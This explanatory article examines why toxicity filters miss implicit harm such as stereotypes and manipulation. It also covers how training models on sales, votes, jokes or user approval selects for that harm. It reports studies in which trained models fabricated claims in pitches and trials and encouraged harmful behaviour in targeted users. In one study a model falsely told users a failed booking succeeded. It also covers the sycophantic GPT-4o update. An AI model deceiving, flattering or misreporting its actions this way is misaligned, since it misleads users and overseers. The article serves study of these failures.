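# Harmful Content That Passes Toxicity Filters Because It Serves an Acceptable Goal

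## What a toxicity filter checks, and what it was not built to see

A toxicity filter is software that estimates whether a text is hateful, insulting or abusive, so that a website or an AI product can block the text, hold it back or send it to a human moderator. News sites run these filters on reader comments, social networks run them on posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on both what users type and what the language model replies. Most are surface filters, which judge a text mainly by its wording, such as slurs, insults and threats. They catch name-calling tolerably well but are much worse at catching harm in polite language, such as a joke that is funny only to someone who accepts a degrading idea about a group, or a sales message that misleads a buyer in a warm and helpful tone.

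### From words to a decision

Suppose a reader posts "You are an idiot" under a news article, and the site checks its comments with Perspective API, a free scoring service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), and it also became the standard tool for research on toxic language. The site sends Perspective the words of the comment, and Perspective returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be abusive. Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, gives this comment as an example with a score of 0.8.

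The site then needs a threshold, a score above which it acts. Coral, a comment system for news organizations, set the default at 0.8. It published comments below the threshold immediately. If a comment scored above it, the commenter could revise the wording. If the new version still scored too high, Coral held it for a moderator, who saw the score and made the final decision. "You are an idiot" scores exactly 0.8, so a tiny change in its score could determine whether Coral publishes it immediately or holds it for a moderator.

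Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.8 reflects the model's confidence under that split. It does not measure how severe the abuse is or how many readers would call it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues therefore dispute the explanation in the GitHub documentation, which is that 0.8 means eight people in ten would find the comment toxic. Researchers still turned the scores into a yes or no, using cut-offs such as 0.7 that they often did not report.

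Perspective also scores the text alone, without information about who wrote it, whom it targets or what came before, so an insult gets the same score whether it comes from an old friend or a stranger. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. That definition fits name-calling, but it doesn't clearly cover a joke that amuses most readers and keeps them reading, whatever the joke implies about the people it mentions.

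Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, warned that the models would miss kinds of toxicity absent from their training data, and recommended against using them for automated moderation. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

### Five kinds of filter

There are several kinds of toxicity filter. *"HOT" ChatGPT* (2023) describes the keyword list, or lexicon, as the first approach to finding hateful and offensive text. This kind of filter flags any text that contains a listed term. A trained toxicity classifier, such as Perspective or the open-source Detoxify, learns from comments that people have labeled, so it can score an insult that isn't on any list.

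A moderation API is a hosted service that checks text for several kinds of harm. The API described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide covers thirteen categories, including hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, and returns a score for each and an overall flag. OpenAI tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

A guard model is a language model trained to label a user's prompt or another model's answer as safe or unsafe under a list of hazard categories. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate something, for example to place a joke on a scale from "not toxic" to "severe toxic".

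Some of these systems have categories for the subtler harms. OpenAI's earlier taxonomy, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues set out in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), counts "derogatory stereotypes" as hateful content. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists stereotypes under "Unethical Acts", along with insults and threats. *Granite Guardian* (2024) checks for social bias separately from profanity, and *Aegis2.0* (2025) has categories for manipulation and for fraud or deception. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of such systems, includes harmful manipulation among its eleven categories. OpenAI's current thirteen categories do not include manipulation, and they cover a stereotype only if it amounts to hate or harassment. Missing categories explain only part of the gap, because listing a harm does not determine how often a model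 will recognize it when it is implicit.

Wording can strongly influence a classifier's judgment. An early version of the model built by Markov and colleagues marked the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team responded with 69,000 synthetic examples, some pairing negative descriptions with social groups and others pairing the same descriptions with random objects, such as a black blanket. These were meant to teach the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is enough by itself to make text hateful, but that the two together might be. Performance on hateful content improved. But a joke can name the group and leave the audience to think of the negative word, which then never appears in the text the classifier checks.

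### Misses and false alarms

Any filter with a threshold makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items it lets through. Its false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items it flags. The invented counts below are for a site with 10,000 comments, 400 of them harmful. That proportion is realistic. Delaval, Yang and colleagues found that under 5% of their French comment dataset, *TOXIFRENCH* (2025), was toxic.

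| Threshold | Harmful comments missed (of 400) | Miss rate | Harmless comments flagged (of 9,600) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 240 | 60% | 48 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 140 | 35% | 192 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15% | 768 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 180 more harmful comments and flags 720 more harmless ones. At 0.5, the false alarm rate is 8%, but nearly seven in ten flagged comments are harmless because harmless comments outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1 here. Unless someone reviews those comments, the site silences the people who wrote them.

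Guard models face the same trade-off. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two versions of a model called Aegis-Guard, a Defensive one that treats borderline content as unsafe and a Permissive one that treats it as safe. Qwen3Guard labels such content "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. The Qwen Team tested both modes on prompts from several benchmarks and reported F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, the same model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better mode depended on what each benchmark's makers had counted as unsafe.

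Toxicity filters differ on which comments count as harmful because people do. In a study by Delaval and colleagues, two qualified annotators agreed on about 90% of a sample of comments, and the researchers treat that as roughly the upper limit for any classifier on the task. Both columns of errors in the table depend on someone having already decided which 400 comments are harmful.

Some harmful comments score too low for any practical threshold to catch. Suppose 40 of the 60 comments still missed at 0.5 contain no hostile words and score below 0.05. Thousands of ordinary remarks about football and the weather also score that low, so to catch those 40, the site would have to flag most of what its readers write.

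### Explicit and implicit harm

Those 40 comments would be cases of implicit harm, which the audience must infer from a stereotype, irony, insinuation or context. Explicit harm appears in overtly hostile words. The distinction comes largely from research on hate speech. *Latent Hatred* (2021), by ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages a person or group because of characteristics such as race or gender. Its six types include stereotypes, language that implies a group's inferiority, and irony, including humor and satire used to demean. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection, uses much the same definitions.

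One example is a tweet from a hate group: "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". No word in it is hostile, but ElSherief and colleagues explain that, coming from that group, the sarcasm attacks Disney for supposedly hiring only people who are not citizens or, really, not white. The same sentence from a trade union in a dispute over work visas might mean something quite different, and a filter that receives only the sentence cannot tell the two uses apart.

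Their method also gives a rough idea of how much implicit hate gets past a keyword list. They took tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, removed those that an existing classifier labeled offensive, and then removed any that contained a term from either of two lists of swear words and slurs. Human annotators labeled some 19,000 of the remaining tweets and classed about a quarter as implicit hate. Hate-group accounts are an extreme source, so that fraction is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, and all three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the tweets.

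Trained classifiers picked up some of the same blind spots from older hate speech datasets, in which many of the examples labeled "hate" contain swear words. Researchers built many of these datasets by searching for slurs or explicitly hateful phrases. In nearly all the public datasets that ElSherief and colleagues compared, around a fifth or more of the hateful examples contained profanity. In their own dataset, the figure was 3.2%.

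### Harm that comes with an acceptable goal

Hate groups use indirect language to keep deniability, but indirect harm can also occur when nobody intends it. In *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2026), Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues asked language models to complete jokes. Their opening example is a punchline from OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. It puns on "bar", meaning either a standard or a pub counter, and draws on the stereotype of the drunk Irishman. The model fulfilled a legitimate request, and the pun needs no slur, insult or threat, but the joke depends on treating drunkenness as common knowledge about the Irish.

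Goal-embedded harm is stereotyping, demeaning framing or manipulation that appears in content because it helps achieve a goal that is acceptable in itself. Here the goal is to be funny, but it could also be to sell a product, win an argument or hold someone's attention.

Stereotyping means relying on a generalization about a social group. Demeaning framing presents a person or group as ridiculous, inferior or out of place. It doesn't have to involve a generalization, as when a caption invites readers to laugh at one man's accent. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. A sales chatbot manipulates when it falsely tells a hesitant customer that the discount ends tonight, and any toxicity filter would pass that message. A single text can do more than one of these things. The "bar" joke, for example, both stereotypes and demeans.

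Stereotyping and hostile wording overlap, but they are different properties, and Dogra and colleagues measured them separately. Across their model-generated jokes, stereotypicality (how far a text relies on a generalization about a group) had a correlation of only about 0.26 with toxicity, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A toxicity score is therefore a poor substitute for a stereotype check. The toxicity results also depended heavily on the tool used. A trained classifier labeled about 71% of the jokes toxic, while an LLM judge labeled about 35% toxic. If the judge is right, at least half of the classifier's flags are false alarms.

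Goal-embedded harm is also a different problem from the jailbreak, which gets more attention in AI safety. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards and obtain content the model is supposed to refuse. The user hides the request for that content, perhaps inside a story or a role-play. Developers can look for the disguise, and Qwen3Guard has a "Jailbreak" label that applies only to what users type. The request for the "bar" joke had no disguise to detect, because whoever made it wanted a joke.

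Checking the output is also difficult, because the feature that makes such content harmful may be the one that makes it succeed. Without the drunk Irishman, the pub meaning in the "bar" joke loses its point. A false deadline sells because it rushes the buyer. Removing the harm may leave a worse joke or a weaker pitch, so anyone who is paid for laughs or sales has a reason to leave it in.

Content can serve an acceptable goal without doing harm. In the study by Dogra and colleagues, the LLM judge gave its top rating, "Hilarious", to 68.7% of the jokes it found free of stereotypes. Its ratings were generous, but they show that a joke did not need a stereotype to get the top one. Harmless content can also share the surface features of harmful content. An Irish comedian can joke about drinking at a family wedding, a satirist can repeat a bigot's line to make the bigot look foolish, and a charity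 can frighten donors with a famine that is real. Perspective already gets some of the easier cases of this sort wrong. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it flagged slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, as well as replies that argue against hate. Simply making a filter stricter about jokes about groups, or about emotional appeals, would cause more errors of that kind.

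## How rewarding sales, votes or engagement can select for harm

Single-objective selection can leave an advertisement with a stereotype or a false claim that nobody asked for. It means generating several candidates, giving each a score H, and keeping the one with the highest H while ignoring everything else about it. H might be predicted clicks, sales, votes, likes or, for jokes, funniness. Advertisers compared versions this way long before language models existed, but a model can write a thousand candidates in minutes, and its developer can then train it on the winners.

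### A small advantage grows near the top

Suppose a company has a model write 1,000 captions for a social media post and ranks them by predicted clicks. Of these, 300 rely on a stereotype. Scores for these captions and for the other 700 follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the stereotyped captions score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. A randomly chosen stereotyped caption would outscore a randomly chosen caption from the other group only about 58% of the time.

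| Captions the company keeps | Share that are stereotyped |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30% |
| The better of two drawn at random | 34% |
| The top 100 | 42% |
| The top 10 | 49% |

The share of stereotyped captions rises because high scores become rare more slowly among them than among the others. About 14% of stereotyped captions score high enough for the top 100, compared with 8% of the others. For the top 10, it is about 1.6% compared with 0.7%, so a stereotyped caption is more than twice as likely to get in. The small difference in average score therefore matters more when the company selects fewer captions.

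Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but the theorem covers any trait of a response. Let g be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the response's rank, expressed as the share of the model's possible responses that score no higher. If a developer draws N responses and keeps the best, the frequency of the trait changes by

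N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and a high rank tend to occur together. For two captions, the covariance is about 0.0176. Doubling it gives the rise of 3.5 percentage points, from 30% to roughly 34%, in the table.

When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring responses. A trait that lowers the scores of most captions can therefore still become more common if it gives a few of them exceptionally high scores. If the model never produces the trait, the covariance is zero and selection cannot amplify it.

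Training on a reward works similarly. In the idealized case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward responses, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the caption scores were the reward, β = 2 would raise the stereotyped share from 30% to 44%.

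This effect depends on the stereotyped captions scoring higher on average. If they scored 0.3 standard deviations lower, they would make up only about 16% of the top 10, and selecting for clicks would reduce stereotyping in the output. Whether harm raises the score has to be measured for each audience and each goal.

### What a filter for explicit harm leaves in the pool

Now suppose the company runs a surface filter before it ranks the captions. Of the 300 stereotyped captions, 100 contain a slur or an insult and 200 only imply the stereotype. The filter removes the 100 with a slur or an insult and nothing else.

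The filter leaves 900 captions, of which 22% are implicitly stereotyped. These implicitly stereotyped captions still have their advantage of 0.3 standard deviations, so they make up about 32% of the top tenth and 38% of the top hundredth. Without the filter, they would have made up about 32% of the top hundredth. Their share rose because they took some of the top places that explicit captions would have held.

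The filter cut the total share of stereotyped captions in the top 1% from 49% to 38%, and the ones it removed were the most hostile. But the company still rewards whatever made the stereotype attract clicks, and the only stereotyped captions left to reward are those the filter cannot detect.

Training can compound this. Suppose the company trains its model until 38% of its captions are implicitly stereotyped, the same share as in the top-scoring 1%, and then selects the top 1% again. If the scores keep the same spread and the same gap between stereotyped and other captions, the stereotyped share of the new top 1% is about 58%, and the filter flags nothing in either round.

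### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing safe and truthful behavior. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to write persuasive or popular text but also to stay faithful to the source.

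For each item, the model wrote two versions, reasoning before each one. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters with short biographies from a dataset of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog. Each character read both versions, wrote down its thoughts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The majority decided the winner.

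El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing version and trains the model to make the winning one more likely. The training minimizes this loss:

Loss(RFT) = −E[ log π(w | a) ]

Here a is the source item, w is the winning text with its reasoning, π(w | a) is the probability the model gives to that text, and E is the average over the training items. This is selection between two candidates on a single objective, and no term in the loss measures whether the text is true.

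The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the characters wrote about the two versions:

Loss(TFB) = Loss(RFT) − λ × E[ Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂) ]

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, tᵢ is the comment from character i, and the sum runs over all 20 characters. The weight on this second part, λ, was 1. Unlike a choice between two pitches, a comment can identify the part of a pitch that worked.

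The trained models then competed against their original versions, with a 50% win rate meaning a tie. In sales, Llama won 56.3% of the time after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback, while Qwen barely improved, at 50.1% and 50.5%. The trained models won between 52.4% and 54.9% of the time in elections, and between 52.4% and 57.5% on social media.

El and Zou looked for harm using probes, which are yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o answered about each output. The table gives the share of outputs that GPT-4o flagged and the relative change from the original model.

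| Task and probe | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
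| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

Most of the rates rose, but many of the large percentage increases reflect small counts. Qwen's disinformation rose 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Its misrepresentation rose 57%, from about 9 pitches to about 15, with almost no gain in sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

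El and Zou's abstract, which they kept for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3 points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen, whose own gain was 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

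The probes are also narrower than their names suggest. The disinformation probe looks for any number or quantitative claim that is not in the source, so it would miss a false claim without a number. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The populism probe looks for phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate might also use. The misrepresentation probe borrows its wording from US consumer law. It is meant to catch cases like a sales pitch that praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description never mentioned silicone. A toxicity filter would have no reason to flag that phrase.

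Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4o on a sample of 100 outputs, but the unsafe encouragement probe missed four of the ten posts that the annotators considered unsafe. El and Zou ran each probe three times and averaged the results. For misrepresentation, the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54% for the original Llama and from 2.54% to 2.73% for the version trained with text feedback. The difference between the two models is small compared with the variation between runs, and repeating the probe does not show how much retraining the model would change the result.

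The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. Social media disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen after text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

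To see whether real people would respond like the simulated ones, El and Zou recruited participants online and kept the answers of the 38 who passed attention checks. Participants saw pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and chose which would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 answers (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou report a p-value of 0.00016, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result. But their calculation treats all 925 answers as independent, even though each person gave about 24 of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

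The human test supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it does not show that dishonesty was the reason. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of this model's pitches for misrepresentation, which would be one or two of the 49, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. The false claims look more like a side effect of training on whichever pitches won. The buyers saw only the two pitches, so they had no way to penalize false claims.

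### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies have a more readily available score than sales or votes, because users can give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such ratings from simulated users. In each round, they trained the model to respond more as it had in conversations with especially good ratings and less as it had in those with especially bad ones, then collected new conversations.

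The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved acceptably almost all the time. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. In another task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters became more harmful in the same way.

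The researchers repeated the therapy-style task with only 2% of simulated users rewarding bad advice, to address the objection that simulating such users had predetermined the result. The model learned to recognize those users from cues in their background. It encouraged harmful behavior in them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

Such targeting makes the problem hard to detect with an average score. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the trained models often did no worse than the original, and the model that targeted the 2% showed no difference. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

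Williams and colleagues also tested a filter similar to the one in the captions example. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini removed the conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped. In the booking task, the model no longer learned to lie about the booking, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This also avoided the bad rating that came with admitting an error, and the filter was less likely to catch it. In the therapy task, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline conversations that remained.

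A milder version of this happened in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

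The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users had responded well. The company relied on users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so an answer that pleased people for the wrong reason could be rewarded in training and then count in favor of the release.

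OpenAI's account is an early self-assessment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. Still, its explanation fits theoretical work by Shapira and colleagues, who show that under light training pressure, a model agrees more with users' false beliefs if agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting them. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments.

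*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that, among conversations that real users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. A developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding conversations that a safety team would want to investigate.

### Stronger training and newer models

Three papers from 2026 test the same idea in other settings, though none reruns El and Zou's tasks. The largest effect appears in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, where Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, with another language model as the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check whether a claim had any basis.

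The prosecutor had three turns. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the 8B model raised that probability by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks outside their training.

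Wei and colleagues then examined which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change their mind were among the strongest, though logical argument also did well. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, so nothing in the training favored honest strategies.

The extra fabrications were not always deliberate. As training went on, the models got worse at recognizing fabricated claims when researchers asked whether the claims were true. Teaching the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfectly accurate at it but hardly reduced their use of dishonest strategies. A prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Subtracting points for each unacceptable strategy worked better but made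 the models less persuasive.

The simulated juror is a weak point, because some of what the prosecutor model learned in training may be ways of influencing the particular language model that played the juror. One of the trained model's lines was "I urge you to update your belief", which is odd to say to a human juror but might well work on a language model that has to report its belief as a number. The juror model also judged which strategies the prosecutor had used.

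El and Zou raise a related concern that their simulated audience, a language model, may simply prefer text in its own style. They also point out that people could soon delegate their shopping to AI agents. A sales model would then be selling to a language model, and a simulated audience would be close to the real one.

Money gives a more objective score than a stated belief. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had language models haggle over groceries such as rice and canned tuna. The seller had a private minimum price and the buyer a private maximum. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B using its share of the gains from each deal as the reward. A judge model that knew both limits rated honesty from 0 to 4.

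Training lowered the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed prices so high that, on average, the buyer paid more than the item was worth to it. In one example where both sides used the same trained model, the offers went past the other side's limit, but a filter that read only the messages would have found nothing wrong because they were bland, pleasant and almost identical to the untrained model's.

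Haggling is a lenient test of honesty because people who haggle expect each other to bluff about their limits. The untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also bluffed, but bluffing didn't help them, and the side that knew both limits usually got the worse deal.

The main counter-evidence comes from customer-service tests. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks that a model knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund to their card, then gives it a business reason to deny the claim without telling it to lie. GPT-5.5 never lied in these tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that El and Zou trained, lied about half the time, so their results may not apply to the best commercial models. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied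 slightly more often than Llama. An incentive in a prompt is also a weaker test than training, because a model that ignores a sentence about company profits might still change after many rounds of reward for sales.

The same paper did train a few open models, but training that favored the company did not significantly increase how often they lied. This is hard to reconcile with the sixfold rise in fabrication at the Old Bailey. The difference may be due to weaker training, since these were small fine-tuning runs on a modest number of conversations, while Wei and colleagues rewarded the model directly over 100 steps. After fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception, the models did not lie noticeably more often under the business incentive, but their lies in control conversations without it were more likely to succeed.

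## Stereotypes in machine-written jokes and satire

Selecting jokes for funniness favors stereotypes only if stereotyped jokes tend to score as funnier. Incongruity theory gives one reason to expect that they do. The theory, which dates back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, holds that people laugh when a punchline breaks the expectation the setup created. In many modern versions, the listener also has to reinterpret the setup so that the punchline fits. "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" works because everyone knows a second meaning of "interest".

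A stereotype can easily supply that second meaning. A writer who ends a joke about an Irishman in a pub doesn't need to prepare the listener, because even people who think the stereotype of the drunk Irishman is false know it and recall it instantly. The writer can also reuse the stereotype in hundreds of setups, whereas a pun has to fit the wording of one. These stereotypes also appear many times in language models' training text, and Dogra and colleagues suspected that models use them as a shortcut to surprise.

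### Ten thousand harmless setups

To test this, the researchers started with about 540,000 jokes from Reddit's r/Jokes forum and used a trained classifier to find the ones that contained stereotypes. They cut off the punchlines, discarded any setup that the classifier still flagged, and drew 10,000 from the rest. By the classifier's standard, each setup was therefore harmless on its own, but a Reddit user had finished it with a stereotype.

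The researchers asked each of six open models, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write five new punchlines for every setup and make the whole joke funny. This produced 300,000 jokes. They then repeated the process, also telling the models to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, such as Robin Williams or Joan Rivers, which brought the total to about 15 million.

An LLM judge rated each joke's funniness, stereotypicality and toxicity on three-point scales, and separate trained models scored the same three properties. The humor scorer was trained to predict the logarithm of a joke's upvotes on r/Jokes. Its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the real votes, so it captured part of the forum's taste and perhaps some of its prejudices.

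Without a comedian's persona, the judge found stereotypes in about 58% of the jokes and the classifier found them in about 55%. Adding personas raised the classifier's figure to 59% but raised the judge's by less than a percentage point. For two of the six models, the judge found slightly fewer stereotypes with personas than without them. Toxicity rose by about five percentage points on both measures. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that some of these comedians are famous for edgy material, so a faithful imitation would include some of it.

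The researchers deliberately chose setups that had already led to a stereotype, to give the models the opportunity to use one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke therefore shouldn't expect a stereotype more than half the time. The researchers also used the same classifier to choose the setups and grade the finished jokes, so any consistent mistake in it would affect both steps.

### How much funnier the stereotyped jokes scored

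For each setup, the researchers kept whichever of five candidate punchlines the humor scorer rated highest, using no other criterion. The middle column of the table gives the average scores of the selected punchlines, and the last column gives the LLM judge's separate verdicts on the jokes.

| Judge's label for the joke | Mean humor score of the winners | Jokes the judge rated "Hilarious" |
|---|---|---|
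| Not stereotypical | 0.834 | 68.7% |
| Subtly stereotypical | 0.869 | 67.9% |
| Strongly stereotypical | 0.891 | 80.9% |
| Not toxic | 0.844 | 62.1% |
| Mildly toxic | 0.863 | 90.5% |
| Severely toxic | 0.900 | 83.0% |

Strongly stereotyped jokes scored about 7% higher than jokes without a stereotype. The gains of 10% to 21% in the abstract are the largest for any single model, and the 21% is for toxicity. The 7% difference is 0.057 on the scorer's scale, while its predictions for Reddit jokes were typically off by about 0.68, twelve times as much. Random errors average out over so many jokes, so the difference is probably real, but a systematic error would not average out. Dogra and colleagues raise the possibility that r/Jokes users upvote stereotypes more readily than other people would, in which case the scorer would have learned the same bias.

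They also argue that the design works like a comparison between stereotyped and other endings to the same setup, which would suggest that the stereotype causes the higher score. But the study keeps only each model's winning joke for each setup, so the averages compare different setups. Setups that invite a stereotype may be funnier for other reasons.

The LLM judge's funniness ratings correlated only weakly with stereotypicality (0.10) and toxicity (0.21). Jokes with strong stereotypes were rated funnier than jokes with none, but jokes with subtle stereotypes, which a surface filter is more likely to miss, were not.

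If a company kept only the jokes that this judge rated "Hilarious", the published percentages imply that strongly stereotyped jokes would rise from about 16% of the jokes to 18%, and stereotyped jokes of either kind from 58% to 59%. Toxic jokes would rise from 35% to 42%. The selection would therefore noticeably increase the harm that toxicity filters are designed to detect, but barely increase the harm they miss. However, the selection is weak because the judge rated about 70% of all the jokes "Hilarious". If a judge with a finer scale picked out the top tenth, those jokes might be more stereotyped.

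Humor scores also varied with the type of stereotype. In Dogra and colleagues' results for one model, OLMo-2 13B, jokes with gender stereotypes averaged 0.780 and those with religious stereotypes averaged 0.747. Jokes that mentioned such a group without stereotyping it averaged 0.746, and jokes that didn't mention any such group averaged 0.669. Jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest, at 0.612. At least in this model, some of the apparent reward for stereotypes may be a reward for jokes about gender or religion, whether or not they stereotype anyone.

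Dogra and colleagues describe a "bias amplification loop", in which models write stereotyped jokes and automated raters reward them. They measured both the writing and the rating but did not train a model on the ratings, which would have completed the loop. They also did not run the jokes through a commercial moderation service or a guard model, so the study provides no miss rate for any deployed filter.

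### Whether a stereotype surprises the model

If stereotypes are a shortcut to surprise, they should leave traces in a model's probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. At position i of a punchline that is n tokens long, let pᵢ(w) be the probability of token w given the setup and the punchline so far, and let yᵢ be the token that the model wrote. Dogra and colleagues used two averages:

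Uncertainty: U = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σw pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w)

Surprisal: S = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Uncertainty is high when the model has many plausible ways to continue, and surprisal is high when it wrote an improbable continuation. Suppose a model gives "pub" a probability of 90% as the next word and "library" 10%. With natural logarithms, its uncertainty is about 0.33, and the surprisal is 0.11 if it writes "pub" or 2.30 if it writes "library".

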